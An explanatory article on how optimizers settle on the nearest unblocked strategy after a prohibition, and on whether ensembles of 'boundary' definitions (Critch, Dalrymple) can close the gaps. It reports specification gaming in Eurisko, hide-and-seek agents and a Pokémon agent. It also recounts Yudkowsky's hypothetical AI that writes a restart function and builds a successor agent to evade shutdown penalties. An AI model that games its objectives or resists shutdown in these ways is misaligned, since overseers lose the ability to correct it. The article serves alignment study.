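# Nearest Unblocked Strategies and Ensembles of Boundary Prohibitions

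## What are a nearest unblocked strategy and an ensemble of boundary prohibitions?

A nearest unblocked strategy is the best-scoring action left to an optimizer after somebody has forbidden the action it would otherwise have taken. An optimizer is a system that searches over possible actions or plans and takes the one that scores highest by its objective, such as a chess program or a software agent that looks for the most profitable trade. The term "nearest unblocked strategy" comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, describes the mechanism. A decision criterion ranks some action x highest, and the designers attach a penalty that they believe covers x and its variants. The next-best action may then be x′, the option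 most similar to x that does not set off the penalty. Because x′ resembles x, it will often do the same harm.

Parents who want their son to sleep forbid him to use his phone after ten at night. The rule doesn't cover the tablet, so he uses that instead.

The *forbidden end* is the harmful outcome a rule-maker wants to prevent, here the lost sleep, not the actions the rule names. A *route* is each distinct way of reaching it, such as the phone, the tablet or a borrowed laptop. A *patch* is a prohibition or penalty that somebody adds after seeing or foreseeing a bad behaviour, such as a second house rule about tablets. Yudkowsky expects patches to fail one after another when the optimizer searches a rich space of options and its designers cannot write down exactly what they value.

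Since nobody can list every harmful act in advance, some researchers have looked for a prohibition defined by what it protects. They propose protecting *boundaries*. A boundary separates the inside of a living system, such as a person, from its surroundings and carries influence in and out. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces a list of examples from the alignment researcher Andrew Critch, which includes a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network and a national border. Critch uses the term for an approximate causal separation between regions of physical space or of some abstract space, not for just any constraint or social norm.

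Boundaries are appealing for AI safety because they look easier to specify than human values as a whole. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's work, presents the hypothesis that most or all active harm from AI comes from forcefully violating the causal separation between people and their environment. For example, murder violates a physical boundary, and mind control violates an informational one. A serious question for this hypothesis is whether harm can also occur without a boundary being crossed, but answering it requires a precise definition of crossing.

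### Critch's formal boundary

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) factors the complete state of the world at each time step into four parts. V, for "viscera", is the inside of the living system, and E is the environment. The boundary between them consists of a passive part, P, and an active part, A. The environment mostly controls P, which serves as the system's perceptions, and the inside mostly controls A, which serves as the system's actions. For a person, V might include the state of the brain and organs, P the light on the retina and the pressure on the skin, and A the movements of the limbs and the voice. The four parts need not occupy separate regions of space.

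A perfect boundary would let the environment affect V and A only by way of P, and would let the inside affect E and P only by way of A. Real systems leak, so Critch measures the leak. *Infiltration* is information that reaches a system's inside or its actions without passing through its perceptions:

Infil = Agg over t of I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

I( Y ; Z | C ) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much, in bits, learning Z improves a prediction of Y for someone who already knows C. "Agg" is any method of combining the figures for the separate time steps into one, such as an average or a maximum. The formula therefore measures how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of the person's next inner state and next actions for an observer who already knows her present inner state, her present actions and everything she perceives.

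Suppose a fair coin lies on a table and a woman's next thought will be either "heads" or "tails". If she looks at the coin and believes what she sees, P already includes the result, so the coin adds nothing to the prediction and infiltration is zero. If an implant writes the result into her brain while her eyes are shut, the coin determines her thought and her perceptions give no information about it, so infiltration is one bit. If the implant makes her thought match the coin only 55% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance, infiltration is about 0.007 bits.

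*Exfiltration* is the counterpart in the other direction, information that escapes from the inside without passing through the system's actions:

Exfil = Agg over t of I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Eₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

A scanner that read the woman's thoughts while she sat still and silent would raise it.

Critch connects infiltration to deciding for oneself. He defines a decision rule as one that predicts the system's next V and A from its present V, A and P, ignoring E. Such a rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. He counts something as a living system only if its boundary and inside together make decisions that preserve this whole arrangement, including the boundary. He calls the resulting object an "approximate directed Markov blanket", and each word in that phrase has led to a dispute or a choice.

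### Why there are many definitions

A *boundary definition* is a precise statement of where a boundary lies and what counts as violating it. Critch's formula yields a family of these definitions because it leaves several settings open. One is how much infiltration is too much. Another is the method of aggregating infiltration across moments, which can reverse the verdict. Suppose the implant writes one full bit into the woman's brain at one moment out of a thousand and does nothing otherwise. The maximum is 1 bit and the average is 0.001 bits, so a limit of 0.01 bits forbids the implant if applied to the maximum and permits it if applied to the average. Both methods permit the weaker implant that tilts the odds at every moment. A third setting is the probability distribution over world histories, which mutual information depends on. If nothing ever happens to a system in those histories,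 almost any boundary drawn around it will seem to hold.

Accounts also disagree about which crossings are violations. The plain-language account in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* treats every crossing as a violation, since it defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. Critch allows some crossings. In his example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex proceeds in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule opens Bailey's membrane, there is a crossing but no violation. A surgeon who operates on a consenting patient commits a violation under the first definition, if the knife counts as infiltration, but not under Critch's.

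The larger dispute is about the Markov blanket itself. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea for networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes everything else irrelevant to predicting it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used blankets to mark where an organism ends and its environment begins, as part of his free energy principle, a general theory of how living systems persist. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that this turns a feature of a model into a thing in the world. They propose calling the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket".

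Bruineberg and colleagues make their argument most clearly with a worked example. They draw a network of 20 variables and find the blanket around one of them, x₁₀. It consists of six neighbours, including x₉. If the analyst instead labels x₉ as the inside, the blanket changes, and x₉ is no longer part of it. The blanket therefore can't be used to discover what is inside, because the analyst must decide that before finding the blanket. They find the same kind of choice in Friston's simulation of a soup of particles. The procedure labels the eight most densely connected nodes as internal and builds its network from electrochemical interactions alone, although the particles also exert Newtonian forces on each other. Bruineberg and colleagues add that the literature treats the blanket variously as a statistical, causal, spatial, epistemic and autopoietic (self-producing) boundary, as though these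 were interchangeable. Anyone who wants to protect people therefore has five candidate definitions of a boundary rather than one. The argument is far from settled, and the published version, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), drew 35 commentaries, several of which defended blankets.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) acknowledges the complaint that many interesting systems appear to have many blankets at once. Early work used blankets that stay in one place, and the paper responds with blankets that move and change along with the object. The alignment researcher Abram Demski had raised a related objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. If the world is drawn as a network with a node for each place and time, an animal that turns left or right depending on what it sees will pass through different nodes in different cases, so no fixed set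 of nodes encloses the animal and only the animal. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this rules out only blankets made of nodes in the network. A blanket can be any variable that makes inside and outside independent, such as the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is. Demski withdrew the objection, as *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* records, but he pointed out that a blanket that isn't made of nodes in the causal network may no longer distinguish inputs from outputs. Critch's P and A depend on that distinction.

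Where a boundary is drawn can determine whether it statistically separates an organism from its surroundings. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) uses a standard model in which simulated chemicals react and diffuse, forming spots that grow and divide like primitive cells. It tests whether a thin boundary around a spot makes the inside statistically independent of the outside. Accounting for the flow of chemical across the edge removed about 38% of the linear dependence between the two, but made the dependence look larger on a nonlinear measure. Accounting for the concentration at the edge removed only about a fifth of the nonlinear dependence. A thick band does screen the inside from the outside, unlike the more obvious thin edge, but diffusion produces such bands around any region of the chemical field, so the band does not single out an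 organism. The spots are toy organisms, so these results are not direct evidence about human skin.

Other papers have given up the yes-or-no question. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) assigns each point in space a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a local blanket separates inside from outside there, so the boundary is a gradient instead of a line. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which presents a theory of agency, uses blankets only to redescribe an organization that has to be established by other means.

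People also want boundaries for different purposes. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), an exchange with the safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), reports that he is interested in boundaries around agents, while the mathematician Scott Garrabrant cares more about boundaries that keep cause and effect local and predictable. After a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries, Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) reported that the participants had each assumed a different ontology and spent their conversations negotiating what words meant.

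### The union rule

Faced with several definitions and no agreed way to choose, a cautious designer might obey all of them. Let X be the set of actions open to the optimizer and U its objective, so that U(x) is the score of action x. Let F be the set of actions in X that bring about the forbidden end. An ensemble is a collection of boundary definitions numbered 1 to k, and Bᵢ is the set of actions that definition i counts as a violation. The *union rule* forbids an action if at least one definition in the ensemble counts it as a violation. The forbidden set is then B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₖ, and the optimizer takes the highest-scoring action outside it. The *gap* is what the rule misses:

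G = F \ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₖ)

that is, every route to the forbidden end that no definition forbids. *Overblocking* is the error in the other direction, the forbidding of harmless or useful actions, and consists of the actions in the union that lie outside F.

Suppose an optimizer is told to acquire an old man's house cheaply. The forbidden outcome is that he loses it without knowingly agreeing. Definition 1 counts touching his skin uninvited as a violation, and definition 2 counts stepping past his fence uninvited.

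| Action | U | In F? | In B₁ (skin)? | In B₂ (fence)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the house and force his hand to sign | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Post him a deed with a false covering letter | 9 | yes | no | no |
| Walk in uninvited to check the roof, then make a fair offer | 5 | no | no | yes |
| Post him a fair offer | 4 | no | no | no |

Without any rule, the optimizer forces his hand. Under the union rule, it posts the false letter, which is the nearest unblocked strategy and lies in the gap. The union rule also overblocks the roof inspection. The letter illustrates a *shared blind spot*, a kind of route that all the definitions fail to cover for the same reason. Both definitions concern bodily intrusion, and a third that protected the man's car would not cover the letter either.

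The case for the union rule rests on uncertainty about which definition is right. If definition j is right, Bⱼ is part of the union, so an optimizer that respects the union respects the right definition without anyone having to identify it. Suppose a designer gives each of five definitions a 15% chance of being correct and allows a 25% chance that none is. Obeying only one of them leaves an 85% chance of having followed the wrong rule, while obeying all five leaves a 25% chance that the correct definition is not among them. Stricter enforcement of the five does not reduce that 25%. The guarantee can also hold when no single definition is correct, provided that the partial ones together cover F, but it fails if there is a route that all of them leave open.

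Dalrymple's plan for safe AI works similarly. In a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he conjectures that there is a set of features of possible futures, all of which humans can understand, such that keeping every feature near zero makes existential safety highly probable. He also supposes that this is feasible, and he hopes to build many of the features from boundary violations. As under the union rule, a plan must pass on every feature, though the features are not rival definitions of one boundary. One commentator on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggested that in principle one must consider all possible ways of drawing boundaries, but immediately called this intractable, so any ensemble that can be built will include only some of them.

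The first drawback of adding definitions is overblocking. According to one explanation of Dalrymple's plan, quoted in the same compilation, an AI that respects boundaries could help prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's Markov blanket. An *allowlist* instead lists the permitted actions and forbids everything else, including routes that nobody thought of. Arbital ends by recommending a similar approach, in which an AI works within conservative categories of approved strategies instead of searching all conceivable policies except a list of forbidden ones.

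## Why does an optimizer settle just outside a prohibition?

A prohibition removes one or more actions from an optimizer's options but leaves its objective unchanged. The forbidden action ranked first because the objective rewards its consequences, and other actions usually share most of those consequences. Those actions ranked just below it, so one of them ranks first after the prohibition. Arbital's *Patch resistance*, a companion to the article on nearest unblocked strategies, gives this as one of two main reasons why a problem tends to reappear somewhere else after a simple fix to an AI system. The other is that what people value is too complicated for a simple description to capture.

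### A scored example

Suppose an optimizer runs the checkout page of a travel website and picks whichever plan earns the most from travel insurance. The forbidden outcome is customers paying for insurance they don't want. The optimizer has six plans to choose from, and profits are given in pounds per hundred customers.

| Plan | Profit | Unwanted insurance? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Add insurance to every basket without mentioning it | 100 | yes |
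| B. Show an "add insurance" box that is already ticked | 90 | yes |
| C. Tell customers, falsely, that the airline requires insurance | 70 | yes |
| D. Offer insurance at a fair price and ask yes or no | 60 | no |
| E. Mention insurance in the confirmation email | 30 | no |
| F. Sell no insurance | 0 | no |

With no rule in place, the optimizer chooses A, which makes its money from customers who pay without deciding to. When the website's owner forbids A, the optimizer chooses B, which keeps nearly all of the profit because most customers who would overlook an extra item in the basket would also overlook a ticked box. If she forbids B as well, the optimizer chooses C. It asks customers a fair question only when she has forbidden all three.

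The optimizer chooses a harmless plan when the best one permitted outscores every harmful plan the prohibitions miss. The owner can therefore get a fair checkout page either by forbidding C too or by making D more profitable. If the insurer paid a higher commission on freely chosen policies and D's profit rose to 75, forbidding A and B would be enough, because the optimizer would choose D over the still-permitted C. It would behave well until somebody, or the optimizer itself, came up with a harmful plan worth more than 75.

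For this reason, a single patch can work. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, describes an agent that Whidden trained to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. It settled in the first town, where animated water and flowers produced a steady supply of new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, so the animations no longer earned reward. The agent then explored the map as he had wanted, because exploring now earned more reward than the alternatives.

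### Penalties and limits

Many designers subtract a penalty from an action's score instead of removing the action. On the travel website, a penalty of £5 on A leaves it at 95, which is still ahead of B, so the optimizer still chooses A. Any penalty above £10 makes it switch to B. A penalty of a million pounds has the same effect as one of £11, because B's score doesn't change.

Arbital illustrates this with a shutdown button. Programmers subtract a million points if an AI deletes its shutdown function or stops it from working. The AI leaves the function alone and writes another one that restarts the AI after a shutdown. The programmers then subtract a million points for continuing to operate after a shutdown, and the AI builds a separate agent to pursue its goals while it is off. Staying in operation makes almost any goal easier to achieve, so the incentive to do so remains after both patches.

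Penalties raise a further difficulty when the requirement is a matter of degree. In an example from *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), the optimizer picks a number x between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos(x), but sin(x) must not exceed some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = π/6, because cos(x) falls as x rises and sin(x) reaches the limit there. At that point, cos(x) is about 0.87.

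If a penalty replaces the limit, the optimizer minimizes cos(x) + c·sin(x) for some fixed c. If c is below 1, the best choice is x = π/2, where sin(x) equals 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the best choice is x = 0, where sin(x) is 0, well within the limit, but cos(x) is at its maximum. No value of c produces π/6. Ramirez and colleagues argue that non-negotiable requirements should be constraints, partly because relaxing a stated limit is visible, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning.

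A hard limit still leaves the optimizer at the edge, because the best permitted point lies exactly on the limit whenever the objective is still improving there, as it is in the example. If the designers set the limit slightly too generously, the optimizer will settle in the area they should have prohibited.

### Next in score, and often similar in form

"Nearest" refers to score. The nearest unblocked strategy is often a close variant of the blocked one because plans of similar form tend to have similar effects, but the optimizer chooses by score alone. Plan B is nearest to A and also resembles it, since both slip an item into a basket. Plan C is next after B, but a lie about airline rules looks nothing like a ticked box. An owner who widened her first rule to cover everything resembling A, such as all pre-selected extras, would still get C.

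### The happiness example

Yudkowsky's main illustration on Arbital is an AI whose goal is human happiness. His assumptions favor the programmers, who have installed the goal successfully and see each bad plan before the AI carries it out. For most of the story, the AI neither deceives them nor stops them from editing its goal. At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then the programmers improve it and give it more computing power.

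| Round | What has widened the options | Highest-scoring plan | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A better understanding of the world | Give people heroin | Penalize the AI for giving people heroin |
| 2 | A slightly smarter AI | Give people cocaine | Penalize each drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs |
| 3 | A slightly smarter AI | Research a new happiness drug that is not on the list | Penalize the AI for forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
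| 4 | Nothing new | Build a separate system that gives people heroin | Include machines in general |
| 5 | Nothing new | Pay humans to give people heroin | Include anyone who gives people happiness drugs against their will, while sparing the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| 6 | Nothing new | Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | Penalize AIs for persuading people to use drugs |
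| 7 | Nothing new | Help landladies with the garbage | None, since all seems well |
| 8 | A much smarter AI, which the programmers can no longer edit against its will | Alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, then look after the twitching bodies | None possible |

The patches fail either because the AI's growing abilities add a plan that nobody had considered, such as the new drug, or because the wording of the last patch missed a plan that was already available, as with the paid humans. The quiet seventh round follows the same rule as the travel website. Helping with the garbage ranks first because no harmful plan that the patches miss outscores it yet. The goal that produced all the earlier plans has not changed.

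The programmers could test their patches in that quiet round, but the kind of test matters. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes two results in a related problem, where AI agents taking coding tests sometimes find the protected answer instead of solving the task. "Route closure" means that a recorded exploit no longer works when replayed against the repaired test. "Empirical channel closure" means that no fresh attempt by a stated set of agents, within a stated budget, reaches the answer by any route. The first does not imply the second, and even the second does not prove that the answer is out of reach. In the happiness example, a fresh search at round 7 would find nothing wrong, because the fatal plan requires a more capable AI.

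Yudkowsky chose the rounds of his thought experiment to make his point, but they are still useful for comparing kinds of prohibition. His programmers name drugs, then methods of giving them, then the parties involved. A prohibition on infiltration, Critch's term for influence that bypasses a person's perceptions, would plausibly cover both forced drugging by anyone and the alteration of brains. It would miss the advertising campaign, since advertisements reach people through their eyes and ears.

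### Three preconditions

Arbital predicts this pattern under three conditions. The first is that the AI chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search that can find a similar result meeting the same criterion when one result is blocked. A sprinkler on a fixed timer doesn't meet this condition. If its owner deletes the Tuesday watering, it waters less and does not look for another way to keep the lawn wet.

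The second condition is a domain so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every relevant neighbour of a forbidden action. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a program that searches for winning moves may not play in the centre. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two. By that measure the program's next choice is a corner, which is the nearest unblocked strategy. But the designers can inspect all nine squares and confirm that no other square is equivalent to the centre, so they can be sure the prohibition does what they intended. They can't do the same when they prohibit heroin, because it has far too many chemical substitutes to check.

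The third condition is that people have no complete specification of what they value in the domain. Chess meets the first two conditions but not this one. It has too many possible positions to list, but the definition of checkmate is exact, so designers don't need an endless series of patches to tell a chess program which final positions count as winning. Yudkowsky notes, however, that a very early chess program might keep throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons and, if its programmers forbade that, start throwing it onto the left edge for the same reasons. Checkmate is just as well defined for that program, but an exact definition helps only if the search is good enough to follow it.

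Arbital argues that no such definition is available for human values. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely complicated. Likewise, "make people happy, but not in a weird way" sounds simple only because the listener already knows what people care about. Changing the goal instead of adding prohibitions runs into the same difficulty. In a second version of Arbital's story, an AI that maximizes smiling proposes to pin people's lips into smiles. The programmers change the goal to the brain states that normally cause smiles, and the AI proposes heroin. After they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that raise levels of the brain's own opiates. When they ask for events that naturally cause happiness, it proposes a simulated world. Each new goal is simpler than what the programmers mean, and maximizing it leads to an outcome they would not want.

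Protecting boundaries might get around the third condition, because designers would have to define only the harm exactly, much as a chess program needs an exact definition only of checkmate.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital article that he doubted anyone would build a system that maximizes one thing and uses an ad hoc penalty to rule out bad solutions, because the approach looked "totally doomed". He read the problem as an argument against explicitly defined goals. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about the first condition. He expected advanced systems to end up maximizing something over a rich space, and he thought this would also be true of the "approval agents" that Christiano favoured, which take the actions a human overseer would approve of.

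Researchers have built such systems, at least for games. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues in which AI agents played in a simulated space without edges. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers added walls around the space and a penalty for going outside it, which stopped the running. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes by exploiting how the simulator handled forces, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the corners of the new walls. Christiano's remark was about designs for advanced AI, so the experiment does not refute it, but it does show how naturally designers respond to an exploit by patching it.

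### Eurisko and the naval wargame

An early observed case comes from Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports that the program designed fleets for the *Traveller* Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on futuristic warships. A designer had about 50 parameters to set for each of up to 100 ships, so nobody could check every design. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, drew lessons from the winners and used them to design the next fleet. It won the national tournament in 1981.

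Most entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It also exploited quirks in the rules:

- One tiny ship was so agile that no normal enemy could hit it. If the battle went badly, Lenat could withdraw the other ships behind it, repair them and in effect start again.
- A crew hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm.
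- The rules required each fleet to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. In an earlier paper of the same series, Lenat explains that warships filled this role and changed places with damaged ships at the front.
- Fighters normally needed a carrier. Eurisko's fighters had just enough equipment to transport themselves, and discarded it once airborne.

The organizers rewrote the rules for 1982, banning the self-transporting fighters, prohibiting repairs and slowing the exchange of places with the tenders. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) quotes Lenat as saying that the organizers announced the final version only a week or so before the event. A week would not have been enough in the first year, but by 1982 the program had general rules of thumb that still applied, and it won again. Most ships in its new fleet were very fast and had no armour. This fleet was the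 best that the new rules allowed, and it was nearly the opposite of the one they were meant to stop.

According to Lenat, the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". His example is a damaged ship that fired on itself and sank so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet. He gives no count, and he was the winning contestant, so the remark is an informed impression. A pure prohibition cannot introduce new loopholes, because forbidding an action removes one option and adds none, as on the travel website. The tournament's organizers instead altered how battles worked, which changed the value of every other design.

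A draft of proposed rule changes from the months before the 1982 event shows how easily this happens. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) suggested dropping repairs, giving every shot at a tiny ship some chance of hitting, and letting fast ships slip between two enemy ships, where only those two could fire back. A reviewer's note in the draft points out that a player might exploit the last change by hiding a huge warship between two small fighters. Housman's complaints show that human players were also searching for loopholes, such as using robot pilots to get around the limit on pilots.

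Eurisko's share of the credit is uncertain. Lenat reviewed its results about every 12 hours of running time, deleted rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave 60% of the credit for the first win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, though he says the program came up with all the innovative designs. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, on the web forum LessWrong, includes the more sceptical view that Lenat probably won the tournament himself and used Eurisko to run tedious simulations. The division of credit matters less for the effect of the tournament's rule changes than for the history of machine discovery, because Lenat and Eurisko were together searching for whatever fleet would win.

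The organizers eventually tried asking Lenat not to compete again, and he stayed away. Johnson reports that they threatened to discontinue the tournament if he entered and won in 1983.

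## How can a person be harmed without any defined boundary being crossed?

In January 2024, a reader of Chipmonk's essay *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) asked which of seven acts would violate a person's boundary, including destroying all her food without touching her body and enclosing her house in concrete while she was inside. Dalrymple answered all seven. His concessions matter especially because his own plan for safe AI relies on boundaries.

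### Four definitions

The simplest definition of a boundary crossing is *bodily contact*, under which the optimizer may not touch a person without her consent, directly or with a tool. The *infiltration above a threshold* definition forbids influence that bypasses a person's perceptions if it exceeds some number of bits on Critch's measure.

Dalrymple defines *piercing* using two models of the world: a detailed physical model, and an abstraction of it in which a person perceives, thinks and acts, and the outside world affects her thoughts only through her perceptions. An action pierces her boundary if it makes the abstract model's predictions worse than they would have been without the action. Dalrymple measures the abstract model's error against the best model that divides the world in the same way but lets influences cross the boundary anywhere.

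Suppose the abstract model gives a woman a 90% chance of leaving her house on a weekday morning, and no rival model predicts better on ordinary days. One night somebody seals the house in concrete. The abstract model still gives her a 90% chance of going out, while a model that lets the concrete act directly on her movements gives a probability near 100% that she will stay in. When she stays in, the abstract model's error is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, because it gave that outcome a probability of only 10%. The rival's error is close to zero, so the concrete has pierced her boundary. If her family had already locked her in, the abstract model would have had the same 3.3-bit error without the concrete, and the concrete would have added none. Dalrymple accepts that more concrete creates no additional error for someone who is already effectively a prisoner.

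*Control over property and resources* extends the boundary beyond the body. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes a boundary as the exclusive abilities to observe certain things and to control certain things, like permission to read and write a computer file. Only the woman can move her own arm, and legally only she may decide what happens to her house. Under this definition, the optimizer may not take, damage or use what belongs to her without her consent.

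The table shows whether each definition counts each of eight harmful routes as a violation. Dalrymple's verdicts are in quotation marks. The other entries follow from applying the definitions.

| Route | Bodily contact | Infiltration above a threshold | Piercing | Property and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy her food supplies | no | no | "Almost surely not" | only if she owns them |
| Enclose her house in concrete | no | probably not | "Probably" | yes, if her rights cover the land or the way out |
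| Show her an advertisement that leads to a bad purchase | no | no | "Maybe" | no |
| Hurt somebody she cares about without her knowing | no | no | no | no |
| Release a little toxic gas, as a billion other machines do | arguable | no, below the limit | no, if small errors pass | no |
| Make her dependent on a service, then withdraw it | no | no | probably not | only if someone promised it |
| Withhold a cure while she is dying | no | no | "Definitely not" | no |
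| Build another agent that does the harm | no, if only the optimizer's own touch counts | yes, if designers measure at the person | depends how far ahead they compare | no, if only the optimizer's own acts count |

Harming a person by hurting somebody she cares about or by withholding a cure crosses no boundary under any of the four definitions, so a rule against crossings under any of them would still permit both. Most of the other ways to harm her cross no boundary under at least three of the definitions.

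### Food, concrete and cures

Destroying a woman's food harms her without touching her skin. It also causes no infiltration if food counts among the inputs that Critch calls P, because the harm then comes from food no longer arriving through the normal channel. Dalrymple therefore says that an AI safety plan must add "a handful of constructive goals" to its prohibitions, and he names clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere.

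He had proposed something similar in 2022. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes his description of a "night watchman", a single powerful AI that would guarantee everyone a baseline of security and do nothing else. Each citizen would have two scores, one for how far anyone has violated their boundaries and one for how far they fall short of baseline access to natural resources. Both are zero at best and negative otherwise, and the watchman's own score would be the lowest of them across all citizens. Taking the minimum stops the watchman from sacrificing one person for a small benefit to many, but it also means only the worst-off person affects the score. If three citizens stand at −1, −2 and −8, the first two could fall to −8 without changing it, and a watchman with any second objective would have a reason to let that happen.

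Constructive goals protect only the needs they cover. An AI that must keep everyone fed cannot starve anyone, whether by burning crops or by failing to deliver them, but it could still leave people without heating, medicine or anything else missing from its goals. Dalrymple's verdict on the withheld cure is firm because he doesn't count omitting a beneficial action as a "counterfactual impact", so withholding the cure makes nothing worse than it would otherwise have been. Only a goal that covers medical care would change that verdict.

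Defining boundaries by property rights would protect the food in some cases. Chipmonk suggested that extending a person's boundary to their property could cover the destroyed supplies, and another commenter objected that his food sources belonged to a farmer. Burning the farmer's fields would violate the farmer's boundary, but an optimizer could buy the harvest instead and let it rot. A designer could extend the woman's boundary to everything she depends on, but then a neighbour who buys the last sack of flour would violate it.

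Another commenter turned this into a general dilemma. He expected that, for any given definition, it would be easy to list ways of torturing or destroying someone without crossing the boundary. A definition wide enough to prevent this would make everybody's boundaries overlap, and people would have to cross them constantly. A theory of implied consent, rather than the boundary, would then have to determine which crossings were acceptable. A critic fairly replied that he had asserted this for every possible definition without proving it, but his dilemma still describes the food example well.

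Some systems do have boundaries that can be defined exactly. The designers of a firewall, for example, can state which messages it may let through, and a proof then covers every case instead of only the tested ones. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the British research funding agency ARIA, Dalrymple said the safe AI programme he directed there would change course to concentrate on tools for mathematical proof. Its leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall with formally verified software. He attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any trouble with defining human boundaries.

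### Influence through the senses

Critch's measure excludes whatever reaches a person through her perceptions, and the concept of piercing excludes most of it too. Dalrymple sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. He distinguishes the usual flow of information through the senses from flows that the abstract model leaves out. Ordinary speech therefore doesn't pierce a boundary, even when it distracts. A sound does pierce one if it causes damage that the model cannot describe as a change in someone's mental state. Certain superstimuli (exaggerated versions of things that people naturally respond to) would also pierce a boundary if they fell outside the conditions in which the model works.

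Dalrymple applied this to two cases about advertising. In the first, someone offers a bad trade to a person who will accept it because of an advertisement she has just seen. He said this was "definitely not" a violation, because the trader exploits a tendency that he did nothing to corrupt. In the second, the trader shows her the advertisement himself. Dalrymple answered "maybe", because unprecedented methods would count as violations but familiar ones would not, and he acknowledged that familiar ones "are already pretty bad". He called this a weak point of the concept. It could get worse over time, because the abstract model describes typical human interactions. If manipulative advertising became typical, an updated model would predict its effects well, and the advertising would no longer count as a violation.

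He suggested two further criteria. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. AI supervisors of roughly human ability, isolated from the outside world, would examine each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This would stop the advertisement and the false covering letter that led the old man to lose his house under the skin and fence definitions. It would not stop influence that contains no message, such as timing a bad offer to follow somebody else's advertisement or removing the better products from a shop. It also depends on human-level supervisors recognizing messages that a superhuman system has disguised. A serious drawback is that the rule would also forbid a superhuman system from explaining a diagnosis to a patient. One commenter thought the proposal was probably "not on the table", because rival countries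 and advertisers already use AI systems to influence people.

He also suggested adopting Mariven's criterion for deception. Applying it requires a model of what a person believes, and Dalrymple warned that describing mental states as beliefs about the world is not entirely accurate. Even a perfect criterion would permit persuasion that deceives nobody.

Consent does not rule out harm either. A commenter on Chipmonk's essay noted that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, as it does nutrients, and he could not see how to tell the two apart without referring to what the cell prefers. Under Critch's test for the two paramecia, there is no violation when the other creature's own decision rule opens its membrane, so the virus's entry would seem not to count as one.

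People also ask for things they later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. They rated each for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or lead her to act against her values. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, where it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for romantic messages, sent them almost word for word and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects received more approval than average.

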